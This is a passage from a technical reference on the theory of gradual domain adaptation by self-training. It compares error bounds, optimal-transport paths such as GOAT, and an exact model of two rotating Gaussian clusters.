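The natural test for a theory of gradual adaptation is whether it gives a better guarantee than leaving the classifier alone. The lemma makes this easy to check, because it applies to any classifier and any two domains. Take the source classifier $h_0$ and apply it directly to the target:

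$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}}(h_0) \leq \varepsilon_0 + \rho\sqrt{R^2+1}\;D.$$

With the constants set to one and $D = 0.5$, this bound adds 0.50 to the source error. Adapting in one step adds 0.56, and adapting in ten steps adds 0.83. The shorter bound adds slightly less, 0.53 and 0.82, but it also never adds less than 0.50.

The comparison doesn't depend on the choice of constants. The proof for one round of self-training uses the same factor, $\rho\sqrt{R^2+1}$, for each step, so the adapted classifier's bound contains that factor times the path length, plus sampling terms. No path is shorter than $D$, so the bound for adapting is never better than the bound for doing nothing.

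This makes sense given the proof, though it would be odd for a theorem about the benefits of adaptation. Step 2 requires only that each new classifier match the old one on the training examples, so the argument also covers a procedure that returns the source classifier unchanged $T$ times. The bound therefore has to allow for that procedure's error.

With unlimited data, the bound is also the same for any number of steps along a shortest path, whatever their sizes. One step of 0.5 adds as much to it as ten of 0.05, or as one of 0.41 followed by nine of 0.01. A term proportional to distance does not account for the margin, which is what makes short steps safer than long ones. The theorem limits the harm that many steps can do but does not show that they help.

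### What the linear bound does establish

Limiting the harm is still worth something. He and colleagues call the new bound exponentially tighter in its dependence on $T$, which is correct.

Along a shortest path, extra steps add only sampling error, which accumulates to about $T/\sqrt{n}$ if we again set constants to one and ignore the last term. To keep this below 0.1 over twenty steps, each step needs 40,000 fresh examples, or 800,000 in total. If we instead divide 42,000 examples among the steps, the number of images Wang and colleagues set aside for the intermediate domains of Rotated MNIST, we can take at most seven steps within the same tolerance. These figures are estimates of how many steps one can take with a given number of examples without much harm, rather than recommendations, and they assume constants that nobody has measured.

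The linear bound is consistent with the case in which Kumar and colleagues made the error double every two steps, because the two results measure steps differently. In that case, each batch of examples that crosses to the wrong side is twice as large as the last. Under $W_\infty$, the steps stay the same size, since no single example moves further than before. Under $W_1$, however, a batch containing a fraction $m$ of all examples and moving 1.1 units adds $1.1m$ to the path length, so the path length doubles along with the error. In the linear bound, this exponential growth appears as a growing $\Delta$.

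The linear bound is also not always tighter. In the sliding example with six steps of half a unit, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues guarantees zero error on the target, given unlimited data. The linear bound adds at least 3 to the error for the same shift. The unadapted source classifier gets half of the target examples wrong, so only the older theorem can show a benefit from adapting gradually here.

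With a perfect source classifier and unlimited data, the linear bound for the ramp loss falls below 1 only if the whole path is shorter than $1/\sqrt{R^2+1}$. This is less than the margin of $1/R$ that Kumar and colleagues allow for a single step, although the two limits are not directly comparable for every shift because the linear bound uses average movement and theirs uses the longest move. For Color-Shift MNIST with the illustrative margin of 4, the linear bound adds at least 7 to the source error, which makes it as uninformative as the exponential bound.

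Wang and colleagues found U-shaped error curves on all four usual datasets with $n$ fixed, and they take these curves as confirmation of the theory. The curves support their broader claim that the number of steps matters and that more is not always better. The curves are weaker evidence for this particular bound, because the formula with unit constants is smallest at one step, and the version with logarithms has a minimum only where the bound is far above 1. A bound that included the benefit of short steps would predict the same shape for a different reason. Wang and colleagues also prove no matching lower bound, so the theory doesn't establish that the error must eventually rise.

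### What later bounds imply

He and colleagues repeat the linear bound and the rule for $T$ in the journal version of the work, but add that it is "still unclear what exact number should be chosen". They suggest trying several numbers of generated domains and comparing the results on target examples that received confident pseudo-labels. This check can miss confident errors, because the pseudo-labels come from the classifier itself. They also report that their method is not very sensitive to the choice, and that tuning is therefore generally unnecessary.

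*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Gradient Flow* (Zhuang, Zhang and Wei, 2024) presents a different kind of trade-off. Its method shifts labelled source examples towards the target in many small moves, keeping their original labels, while an additional force pushes them away from the decision boundary. The classifier retrains on the shifted examples after every $\alpha$ moves, so the examples make $\alpha T$ moves over $T$ generated domains. Every domain uses the same source examples, so a larger $T$ neither adds new data nor divides a fixed total among more domains.

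Their bound has one term for the distance the examples travel, which grows in proportion to $\alpha T$, and another for the distance that remains to the target, which shrinks geometrically with $\alpha T$. An intermediate value of $\alpha T$ can therefore give the lowest bound.

But this best value is for the total number of moves, not the number of times the classifier retrains. Fixing $\alpha T$ also fixes the two parts, while each retraining still adds a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bound favours making all the moves first and retraining once at the end. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by varying $\alpha$ while keeping the total number of moves fixed, and found that updating the classifier gradually worked better than updating it only in the last generated domain. Much as with the linear bound, the experiment shows a benefit from intermediate retraining that their bound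 doesn't explain.

Zhuang and colleagues come closest to a published criticism of Wang and colleagues. When they restate the linear bound for comparison, they leave out the $1/\sqrt{nT}$ term, and the remaining bound can only get worse as steps are added to a given path. They don't draw that conclusion, and object instead that the shortest path, which the bound favours, is hard to find without labels. In their experiments they set the number of domains by measurement, moving the examples until the Wasserstein distance to the target reaches its minimum.

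Another way to improve on linear growth is to reject doubtful pseudo-labels, as many implementations already do. He and colleagues, for instance, drop the 10% of examples on which the classifier is least confident. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, give what they describe as the first theoretical justification for such thresholds. Their bound separates the error among accepted pseudo-labels from a coverage penalty for rejected examples. A stricter threshold reduces the error but increases the penalty.

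Under conditions that Heidarizadeh and colleagues call mild, both terms grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 100 would then roughly double their contribution, whereas a linear term would grow tenfold. For the total to grow like $\log T$, the error added in round $k$ has to shrink roughly like $1/k$, so the hundredth round can add only about a hundredth as much error as the first. It is not obvious that a classifier trained on 99 generations of pseudo-labels will add so little. The bound also has separate terms for domain shift and sample size, so the logarithmic terms alone don't determine the best number of steps.

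Saberi and colleagues go further and claim to eliminate error propagation in two theoretical settings, including the one with Gaussian classes. Such a guarantee makes extra steps harmless once each domain has enough examples, but it gives no reason to take more than the limit on step size requires.

Measurements on generated domains suggest that some error accumulation is normal in practice. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) estimates pseudo-label accuracy along the chain for Cora and CiteSeer, two datasets whose examples are linked in a graph. Generated domains have no true labels, so the paper compares each generated example's pseudo-label with the label of the nearest example in a sequence of real intermediate graphs. Accuracy falls from source to target, as the bounds predict. How fast it falls depends on a parameter that controls how quickly the chain advances. Larger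 values mean fewer domains, and moderate values keep the labels more consistent. This is some evidence that the spacing of domains matters in a way that a bound based on total path length doesn't capture, although the labels used for the comparison are themselves estimates.

Other recent methods change what counts as a step. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* labels each domain one batch at a time and updates the classifier before labelling the next batch, arguing that a better classifier will make fewer mistakes on the later batches. This adds updates without adding data or shortening the distance between domains. Training each update on a smaller batch would only make the linear bound larger, so the bound can't explain any gain from it. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* models the entire shift as a continuous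 movement from source to target and credits this with reducing the accumulation of errors. One can generate any number of intermediate domains from a continuous path, but must still choose how many times to retrain along it.

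## The shortest path and whether it is the right one

The linear bound grows with the total length of the path, so it favours the shortest path available. Wang and colleagues concluded that anyone who can construct the intermediate domains should keep them as close as possible to the Wasserstein geodesic between source and target. Their experiments don't test this advice, because they vary the number of steps and examples along a path chosen in advance. On Rotated MNIST that path is the rotation, which is not the shortest path in pixel space. He and colleagues later built a method on this advice, Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport (GOAT).

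The worked examples below are this reference's own calculations, except where the text attributes them to a paper.

### Sliding and fading

To construct a Wasserstein geodesic, we match the source mass to the target mass at the least total cost, then move the mass of each matched pair in a straight line from its source position $x$ to its target position $y$. All the mass leaves and arrives together, and at a fraction $\lambda$ of the way, the mass of each pair is at $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda y$. This is also known as displacement interpolation.

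Suppose the source is a Gaussian cloud centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is the same cloud centred at 10. Halfway along the geodesic, the distribution is a single cloud of the same width centred at 5. Another way to blend the two is to fade the source out while fading the target in. Halfway through, half of the mass is around 0, half is around 10, and almost none is near 5.

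We can compare the lengths of the two paths by treating the clouds as points a distance $D$ apart and dividing each path into $T$ equal steps. Each step of the slide moves all the mass a distance $D/T$, while each step of the fade moves a fraction $1/T$ of the mass the whole distance $D$.

| Distance | Length of the slide | Length of the fade |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | $D$ | $D$ |
| $W_2$ | $D$ | $D\sqrt{T}$ |
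| $W_\infty$ | $D$ | $DT$ |

Under $W_1$, the fade is as short as the slide for any two distributions. The linear bound allows $W_1$, so it can give both paths the same guarantee even when self-training succeeds on one and fails on the other. In the earlier sliding example, classes at −1 and 1 moved to 2 and 4 in six steps, and the boundary followed them without an error. If the source fades out over six steps instead, each step still has a $W_1$ size of 0.5. But new examples appear at 2 and 4 from the first step, and the old boundary at 0 assigns them all to class B. The boundary stays where it is as long as some examples remain at −1 and 1, so half of the target examples end up with the wrong label.

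He and colleagues state that a path has the minimum length only if its domains lie along the geodesic, which they define by sliding. This is false for $p = 1$, where the fade also has the minimum length. The advice to follow the shortest path therefore rules out fading only if $p > 1$.

### Why no path is shorter than D

Take three domains, with a cheapest plan for moving the first onto the second and another for moving the second onto the third. Carrying out one plan after the other moves the first domain onto the third. The direct distance for any grain of mass is at most the sum of its two legs, and averaging over the grains preserves this inequality for every $p \geq 1$ (for $p > 1$ this is Minkowski's inequality). The cheapest direct plan can't cost more than the combined one, so

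$$W_p(\mu_0, \mu_2) \leq W_p(\mu_0, \mu_1) + W_p(\mu_1, \mu_2).$$

Adding one domain at a time extends this to a whole chain:

$$D = W_p(\mu_0, \mu_T) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_p(\mu_{t-1}, \mu_t) = T\Delta.$$

Placing $T-1$ domains at equal intervals along the geodesic shows that it attains the minimum. Between neighbouring domains, every grain can move $1/T$ of its full distance, so each step has length at most $D/T$. The $T$ steps must add up to at least $D$, so each is exactly $D/T$.

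### How GOAT builds the path

In practice, the source and target are finite sets of examples. Let $x_i$ be the $m$ source examples and $x'_j$ the $n$ target examples. A linear program finds the weights $\gamma^*_{ij}$, which specify how much mass goes from $x_i$ to $x'_j$. The intermediate domain at step $t$ is then

$$\mu_t = \sum_{i,j} \gamma^*_{ij}\; \delta\!\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\,x_i + \frac{t}{T}\,x'_j\right),$$

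where $\delta(z)$ is a unit of mass at the point $z$. (The published formula has an extra factor of $1/m$, which is unnecessary because the weights already add up to 1.)

A solution needs at most $m+n-1$ matched pairs, so the generated domains don't become much larger than the original data. The time needed to find the exact solution grows roughly as $n^3 \log n$ when both sets have $n$ examples, so for large datasets He and colleagues suggest an approximation that takes closer to $n^2$ operations. The approximation spreads small weights over many pairs, so they discard the pairs with the smallest weights.

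GOAT uses the first two layers of the source network as an encoder and computes the matching on the resulting features instead of raw inputs. It then runs gradual self-training through the generated domains. When some real intermediate domains are available, it generates a separate path between each pair of neighbouring domains. Generating more domains doesn't add new data or split a fixed amount of data among more domains.

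### Whether the steps should be equal

In their abstract, He and colleagues say that the intermediate domains should be "placed uniformly along the Wasserstein geodesic". The linear bound supports following the geodesic but not spacing the domains uniformly, because it depends only on the sum of the step sizes.

The result is the same if we keep the individual steps $\Delta_s$ in the proof instead of replacing them by their mean. The proof adds the discrepancy to a bound on the average error over all domains. Step $s$ has weight $(T+1-s)/(T+1)$ in that bound, since it affects every later domain, and weight $s/(T+1)$ in the discrepancy. The weights add up to 1 for every step, so moving a long step earlier or later doesn't change the total.

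Equal spacing does follow if the penalty for a step is a convex function of its length, meaning that each additional unit of length costs at least as much as the one before. For a fixed number of steps and a fixed total length, the sum of such penalties is then lowest when all steps are equal. The factor $2/(1-R\Delta_t)$ from the older theorem has this property once we take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. With five steps and a target three margins away ($RD = 3$), the source loss is multiplied by the following totals:

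| Step sizes $R\Delta_t$ | Total factor |
|---|---|
| 0.6 five times | 3,125 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 4,444 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 10,884 |

These totals leave out sampling error, and including it changes the answer. The sampling error from each round is multiplied only by the factors of later steps, so the first step's factor multiplies only the source loss. If the source loss is zero and every step uses the same number of fresh examples, the bound is lower when the longest step comes first.

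The margin may also change along the path, and then equal steps are no longer best. Suppose three steps must cover a distance of 1.5, and the margins at their starting points are 1, 0.5 and 1. With equal steps of 0.5, the middle step would be as long as its margin, so the theorem would not cover it. The product of the factors is lowest when each step is shorter than its margin by the same amount, here 1/3, which gives steps of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.67. So the steps should be shorter where the classes are close together.

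Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Pave Your Own Path*, make the penalty convex from the start. They adapt models to graphs, such as citation networks, and use a distance that compares both the attributes of the nodes and the links between them. Their bound is

$$\text{target loss} \leq \text{source loss} + C_f\,\delta\,T + C\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t^{\,q}, \qquad q > 1,$$

where $\delta$ limits how far each new model's outputs differ from the previous model's on the same graph, and $C_f$ and $C$ are constants. The sum is lowest for equal steps along a geodesic, where it equals $CD^q/T^{q-1}$. This falls as $T$ grows while the term $C_f\delta T$ rises, so there is a best number of steps,

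$$T \approx \left(\frac{(q-1)\,C}{C_f\,\delta}\right)^{1/q} D.$$

This formula is more useful than the one from the linear bound because the best $T$ grows in proportion to the distance, so the best step size stays the same. The intermediate graphs are generated from the same two graphs, so again using more steps neither adds data nor splits it among the steps.

However, the assumption behind the formula is too strong. Zeng and colleagues assume that the loss of a fixed model changes by at most $C\Delta^q$ when the graph changes by $\Delta$. Over a geodesic with $T$ equal steps, the model's loss can then change by at most $CD^q/T^{q-1}$ in total. This bound goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the model would have the same loss on the source and the target, and there would be nothing to adapt to.

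The margin is a better reason for a convex penalty. If a Gaussian class with standard deviation $\sigma$ has its centre a distance $m$ from the boundary and moves towards it by $\Delta$, the boundary mislabels a fraction $\Phi((\Delta-m)/\sigma)$ of the class, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fraction is convex in $\Delta$ up to $\Delta = m$ and concave beyond it. Equal spacing is therefore sensible when there are enough steps to make each one shorter than the margin, but the argument doesn't apply when there are too few.

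### A shortest path that swaps the classes

The main objection to the shortest path is that, without labels, it may match the wrong examples. Suppose class A is at $(1, 0)$ and class B is at $(-1, 0)$, and the target is the same pair rotated by 120 degrees about the origin. Class A is then at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and class B is at $(0.5, -0.87)$.

Each class has moved 1.73 units from its old position, but its new position is only 1 unit from the other class's old position. Without labels, the matching that minimizes total distance therefore pairs each class's old position with the other class's new one. If we generate domains along this path, the classifier adapts smoothly in small steps but ends up misclassifying every target example.

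If we knew the labels, we could match each class to itself and slide it along the straight line. This would avoid the swap but bring the classes closer together on the way. Halfway, class A is at $(0.25, 0.43)$ and class B is opposite it, so the gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 1. A rotation takes each class along an arc of length 2.09 and keeps the gap at 2 throughout. With the margin measured from a boundary midway between the classes, the three routes compare as follows:

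| Route | Length | Narrowest margin | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, without labels | 1 | 0.87 | all wrong |
| Straight, each class to itself | 1.73 | 0.5 | correct |
| Rotation | 2.09 | 1 | correct |

Because the straight route has a narrower margin, we need $R = 2$ to apply the theorem of Kumar and colleagues to it with zero loss at the midpoint. Each step must then be shorter than 0.5, and there must be at least four steps. For the rotation, $R = 1$ and three steps are enough. With the best number of steps for each route, the bound multiplies the source loss by about 11,200 for the straight line and about 250 for the rotation. Neither bound is a useful guarantee, but the rotation's is much better even though its path is longer.

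The difference also appears in the error rate itself, without using a bound. If each point becomes a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 2.3% everywhere along the rotation, but 15.9% at the midpoint of the straight route. For a turn of 180 degrees, the straight route would bring the two classes to the same point.

The swap is worse than a narrow margin because the unlabelled data gives no sign of it. The swapped route is the shortest of the three and has a wide margin. The data could also have changed this way, since turning the source by 60 degrees in the other direction produces the same unlabelled target. Saberi and colleagues limited the size of their steps to prevent this kind of exchange between two Gaussians. The limit doesn't help here, because the generated path leads to the wrong labels however short its steps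 are.

### What GOAT assumes about features

He and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that GOAT doesn't have to follow a straight line in the space of inputs. In pixel space, moving an image along a straight line only changes the brightness of each pixel. The distribution shifts gradually, but an image halfway between an upright digit and a tilted one looks like a double exposure. He and colleagues show that digits generated this way don't resemble rotated ones. Interpolating instead in the feature space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and reconstructs them, approximates rotation well.

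Their theory still requires that two examples with identical features have the same chance of belonging to each class, whichever domains they come from. *SWAT* (2025), another method for gradual adaptation, lists the same condition for inputs as one of the field's two core assumptions, alongside small steps. In Portraits, a feature space that recorded only hair length would probably violate this condition, because long hair became more common among men over time.

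He and colleagues rely on this assumption to measure distances without labels, but the 120-degree example shows that it isn't enough. The assumption holds there, since the source and target have no points in common and no two examples with the same position have different labels. It also holds along the whole rotation, because the arcs of the two classes never meet. Yet the distance is 1 without labels and 1.73 with them.

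GOAT needs the stronger condition that the optimal matching pairs examples of the same class. In the example, this holds for turns of less than 90 degrees and fails for larger ones. More generally, no class can shift so far that matching it to a different class becomes optimal. This is similar to the requirement that a step be shorter than the margin, but it applies to the whole distance between two real domains rather than to the steps generated between them.

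Suitable features can satisfy the stronger condition. Suppose the encoder records only each point's angle, from 0 to 360 degrees. Classes A and B are then at 0 and 180 in the source, and at 120 and 300 in the target. The matching that moves the points least sends 0 to 120 and 180 to 300, which is correct. But if the encoder records angles from −90 to 270, class B in the target is at −60 instead of 300. The matching that moves the points least then sends 0 to −60 and 180 to 120, which swaps the classes.

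Both encoders describe the same unlabelled data without loss, and both satisfy the published assumption. If we have only the source and the unlabelled target, we need target labels to tell which encoder is right, because any test on those data gives the same result whether the classes turned by 120 degrees or by 60 degrees the other way. High confidence in the pseudo-labels doesn't help, since the classifier separates the two groups equally well in both cases. In this idealised setting, one labelled target example would be enough.

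### How a real intermediate domain helps

Unlabelled data from a point on the true path can also prevent the swap. Suppose we observe the two classes after a turn of 60 degrees. Each class is now 1 unit from its old position and 1.73 units from the other's, so the matching from the source is correct, and so is the matching from this domain to the target. The two straight segments have a total length of 2, and the margin never falls below 0.87, so the intermediate domain also recovers most of the margin lost on the straight route from source to target.

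In this example, the domain must be observed after a turn of between 30 and 90 degrees, so that neither gap reaches 90. If we observe it after 10 degrees, 110 degrees remain and the second matching swaps the classes. More real domains bring the generated path closer to the true one. With three of them at equal intervals, each gap is 30 degrees and the margin stays above 0.96. Generating more domains between the same real ones does not bring the path closer, because they lie on the segments that the matching has already determined.

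The results for GOAT on Rotated MNIST fit this account. When two real domains divided the range from 0 to 45 degrees into gaps of 15 degrees, He and colleagues found that optimal transport matching worked almost as well as pairing each image with its own rotated copy. Without a real intermediate domain, generated domains gave no improvement. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* likewise reports that a single real domain helps most when it is near the midpoint of a 60-degree rotation.

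### Paths that take the classes into account

Since the trouble comes from matching without labels, one remedy is to penalize matches between examples of different classes. *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) does this for a related problem, in which the target contains only some of the source classes. Its cost function compares the classifier's predictions for the two examples and adds a penalty when their classes differ, using predicted classes for the target because it has no labels.

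This can correct individual mismatches when most predictions are right, but it can't prevent the swap in the 120-degree example. There, the source classifier puts its boundary midway between the two source classes, so it predicts class B for the new position of class A and class A for the new position of class B. The penalty would then favor the wrong matching even more. Small steps between real domains avoid this because the predictions are more reliable at each step.

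*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* uses the source labels, which are known to be correct. Its method, FlowGDA, trains one network to carry features from each domain to the next and another to carry labelled source features to the current domain. An additional loss penalises transported source examples that the original source classifier no longer classifies correctly. Removing this loss reduced accuracy on all four of the usual datasets.

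The paper proves that a low value of this loss limits the error on the transported source examples, which isn't the same as limiting the error on real target examples. In the 120-degree example, the source classifier predicts class A wherever the first coordinate is positive. If the features stay fixed, it classifies class A correctly when class A is carried to class B's target position, $(0.5, -0.87)$, but not when it is carried to its true position, $(-0.5, 0.87)$. The loss would therefore favour swapping the two classes. FlowGDA also trains its encoder, which might change the features enough to avoid this, but the encoder has no target labels to learn from either. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes ordered intermediate domains and classes that largely keep their meaning along the path.

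*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* shows another weakness of matching, which is that the best destination may not be unique when a source cluster is equally far from two target clusters, as each class is after a turn of exactly 90 degrees in the example above. The paper adds an entropy term that makes the solution of its main optimisation problem unique, which makes training more stable. But a unique solution can still match the wrong classes, because the transport objective contains no labels. The paper adopts the usual assumptions of gradual adaptation without discussing when they hold.

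The gradient-flow method of Zhuang and colleagues addresses the loss of margin more directly, by pushing the moving examples away from the decision boundary. This could bend the path outwards where a straight line would bring the classes together. The method doesn't determine which target group each class should move towards.

Knowledge of what causes the shift can determine the path. Dardeno and colleagues build a path from a bridge to an aeroplane out of physical and simulated structures, by varying properties such as geometry and material. They prefer short paths and align neighbouring structures with a method based on geodesics, but the physical parameters determine the overall route. They also use labels from the intermediate structures where available. They cite an earlier argument by Caseiro and colleagues that geodesics may be too restrictive when a shift has several causes, and that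 smooth curves through several domains may fit better.

Such knowledge is not always available. Nobody has a simulator for how yearbook photographs changed between 1930 and 2010, although the photographs from the years in between constrain the path in much the same way. When there are neither real intermediate domains nor a model of the shift, the best path has to be constructed from unlabelled target data alone. Wang and colleagues left this problem open in 2022, and the 120-degree example shows that in some cases no method can solve it without further assumptions.

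## A case that can be solved exactly: two rotating clusters

The 120-degree example put each class at a single point. If we spread each class into a round cloud and fix the rule that trains the classifier, we can calculate the error that gradual self-training leaves instead of bounding it. We take the rule from *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020), which applies it to stationary clouds. The calculations for rotating clouds are our own unless we attribute them to a paper.

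### The model

Two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In this section, $m$ is the length of $\mu$. A classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1. If $w$ is at an angle $\varphi$ from $\mu$, the classifier's error rate is $\Phi(-m\cos\varphi)$, with $\Phi$ as before. At $m = 1$, even the best classifier ($\varphi = 0$) gets 15.9% of examples wrong, because the classes overlap.

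The source classifier starts at $\varphi = 0$. The clouds then rotate about the origin through a total angle $\Theta$ in $T$ equal steps. After each step, the old classifier gives every new example $x$ a pseudo-label $\hat y$ of +1 or −1, and the new classifier points along the average of $\hat y x$.

### One round of self-training

We can find that average from the positive class alone, because in the negative class $\hat y$ and $x$ both flip sign, so $\hat y x$ has the same distribution. A positive example is $x = \mu + z$, where $z$ is the noise. Its pseudo-label $\hat y$ is the sign of $m\cos\varphi + g$, where $g = w \cdot z$ is a standard normal variable.

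- The label is wrong with probability $\Phi(-m\cos\varphi)$, so its average is $1 - 2\Phi(-m\cos\varphi)$. This multiplies $\mu$.
- Noise perpendicular to $w$ has no influence on the label and averages to zero. Noise along $w$ does influence it, since a large positive $g$ makes the label positive, and this leaves a term in the direction of $w$.

Together, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat y x] = a\,\frac{\mu}{|\mu|} + b\,w, \qquad a = m\,(1 - 2\Phi(-m\cos\varphi)), \qquad b = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-m^2\cos^2\varphi/2}.$$

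The first part points in the correct direction and the second repeats the old classifier. The new angle $\varphi'$ satisfies

$$\tan\varphi' = \frac{b\sin\varphi}{a + b\cos\varphi}.$$

For small angles, this is $\varphi' \approx c\,\varphi$ with $c = b/(a+b)$. At $m = 1$, $a$ is 0.68, $b$ is 0.48 and $c$ is 0.41, so each round removes more than half of the error.

### A jump of 60 degrees and a jump of 120

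With unlimited data and $m = 1$, a single jump of 60 degrees leaves an error of 40 degrees, while six steps of 10 degrees leave an error of 7.6 degrees. Without adapting, the error rate on the target would be 30.9%. The single jump reduces it to 22.1%, and the six steps reduce it to 16.1%.

The small-angle formula explains the second result. Each step adds $\Theta/T$ to the error, and retraining multiplies the sum by $c$. After a few steps the two balance, at

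$$\varphi \approx \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\Theta}{T},$$

which is 7.1 degrees here. The classifier stays a fixed angle behind the clouds, however long the rotation continues.

A jump of 120 degrees fails because the old classifier mislabels 69% of the target examples, which makes $a$ negative and points the update away from $\mu$. The angular error grows to 140 degrees. Further rounds on the target increase it to 160 and 171 degrees, and then towards 180, where the classifier has the classes exactly reversed. The boundary between success and failure is a jump of 90 degrees, where the pseudo-labels are no better than random guesses.

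The angle that has to stay below 90 degrees includes the error left over from earlier steps. Two steps of 60 degrees therefore also fail, because the first leaves an error of 40 degrees and the second raises it to 100. Over a long rotation, each step has to be much smaller than 90 degrees, since a round at $m = 1$ can remove at most 21 degrees of error. If the steps are larger than that, the classifier falls further behind each time, and its error eventually passes 90 degrees.

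| $m$ | Lowest possible error rate | Shrinkage $c$ | Longest sustainable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.79 | 6.6° |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.41 | 21° |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05 | 46° |

Better separated classes allow longer steps, as they do with the ceiling of $1/R$, but here the limit follows from the overlap of the clouds, without assuming a margin.

### The last steps matter most

Each round shrinks everything left over from earlier rounds, so the error on the target depends mainly on the last few steps. If step $s$ has size $\Delta_s$, the small-angle formula gives

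$$\varphi_T \approx \sum_{s=1}^{T} c^{\,T-s+1}\,\Delta_s.$$

With six 10-degree steps, the last step contributes about 4 degrees to the final error and the first about 0.05. In this model, taking long steps first and short ones last is therefore better than taking equal steps, as long as the long steps stay safely below 90 degrees.

The extreme version of this is to jump the whole 60 degrees at once and use the other five rounds to train on fresh target data. That leaves an error of 0.7 degrees, compared with 7.6 for the six equal steps. So in this model, intermediate domains are needed only for rotations of 90 degrees or more.

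The model seems least like real data here, since repeated self-training on the target barely helped with rotated digits. Labels that are 69% correct are a good enough start for two symmetric clouds, but with ten digit classes, most of the source classifier's labels are wrong and its mistakes may not cancel out.

### Adding sampling noise

With $n$ examples per step, the average of $\hat y x$ is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $\mu$. The average has a length of about $a+b$, so each round adds $(d-1)/(n(a+b)^2)$ to the squared angle, in radians. The next round multiplies the earlier contributions by $c^2$, and after many rounds they sum to

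$$\frac{d-1}{n\,(a+b)^2(1-c^2)}.$$

If each step brings $n$ fresh examples, this limit doesn't depend on $T$. More steps reduce the lag behind the clouds and leave the noise where it is, so the error falls and then levels off. If a fixed total $N$ is divided among the steps, then $n = N/T$ and the squared error is about

$$\left(\frac{c\,\Theta}{(1-c)\,T}\right)^2 + \frac{(d-1)\,T}{N\,(a+b)^2(1-c^2)}.$$

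Now there is a best number of steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$T^* = \left(\frac{2\,b^2\,\Theta^2\,(1+c)}{(1-c)(d-1)}\; N\right)^{1/3}.$$

For $m = 1$, $d = 50$, $N = 10{,}000$ and a rotation of 60 degrees, $T^*$ is 6.3. The formula gives errors of about 16, 12, 14 and 19 degrees for 3, 6, 12 and 24 steps. The values in the table below come from applying the update round by round, with the sampling noise at its average size, rather than from the small-angle approximation.

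| Steps $T$ | Unlimited data | 10,000 fresh examples per step | 10,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7° | 39.9° | 39.9° |
| 3 | 16.2° | 16.7° | 17.7° |
| 6 | 7.6° | 8.5° | 12.2° |
| 12 | 3.6° | 5.2° | 13.6° |
| 24 | 1.8° | 4.2° | 18.5° |

The middle column continues to fall towards 3.8 degrees. The last column is U-shaped, with its lowest point at six or seven steps.

Because of the cube root, the best number of steps grows slowly with the data. With eight times as many examples, the best number of steps doubles and the error halves. The best number also grows with the distance. A rotation twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many steps, so each step should be about a quarter longer. Under the exponential bound, by contrast, the best step size was the same at every distance. More dimensions add noise per example, which lowers the best number of steps. Better separated classes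 also need fewer steps, and at $m = 2$ two or three are enough for the same 60 degrees.

Getting $T$ slightly wrong makes little difference, since any choice from 5 to 10 steps comes within about one degree of the best. Even going from 6 steps to 24 raises the error rate only from 16.4% to about 17.1%, because a classifier that is 18 degrees off still labels most examples the same way as the best one. Taking a single step is much worse, with an error rate of 22%.

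### Why the errors don't add up

Under the earlier simplification that errors add up, going from 6 steps to 42 multiplied the sampling error by 7 with $n$ fixed and by about 18.5 with $N$ fixed. In the rotating model, the same change leaves the sampling error unchanged with $n$ fixed and multiplies it by about 2.6 with $N$ fixed.

The difference comes from the unlabelled examples, which contain information about where the clouds are now. A wrong pseudo-label subtracts $\mu$ from the sum instead of adding it, which reduces $a$ but doesn't tilt the first part of the update away from $\mu$. Only the second part, a fraction $c$ of the total, carries the old error forward. This argument doesn't work in the worst-case proofs, which must cover data in which the mistakes all push the boundary the same way.

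Several assumptions are doing the work here, and the result is quite sensitive to some of them.

**The training rule.** Fitting the pseudo-labels by ordinary least squares instead of averaging multiplies the tangent of the new angle by $1 + m^2$. At $m = 1$, the factor by which each round shrinks the error rises from 0.41 to 0.83, and six steps of 10 degrees leave an error of 44 degrees instead of 7.6, even with unlimited data. Oymak and Gulcu point out that least squares becomes averaging under a very strong ridge penalty, which penalises large weights. Regularisation therefore determines how quickly the classifier follows the data, which may partly explain why Kumar, Ma and Liang needed it on rotated digits.

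**A gap between the classes.** Oymak and Gulcu also study a mixture whose two classes meet in the middle and together form a single stretched Gaussian. They prove that self-training by least squares without a penalty then returns exactly the old direction. Averaging still improves the classifier, and so does any positive ridge penalty.

If the clouds aren't round but have a standard deviation of 1 along $\mu$ and $s$ in the direction of the error, each round multiplies a small error by $cs^2$. At $m = 1$, this factor exceeds 1 once $s$ is above about 1.55, so small errors grow in every round even without any shift.

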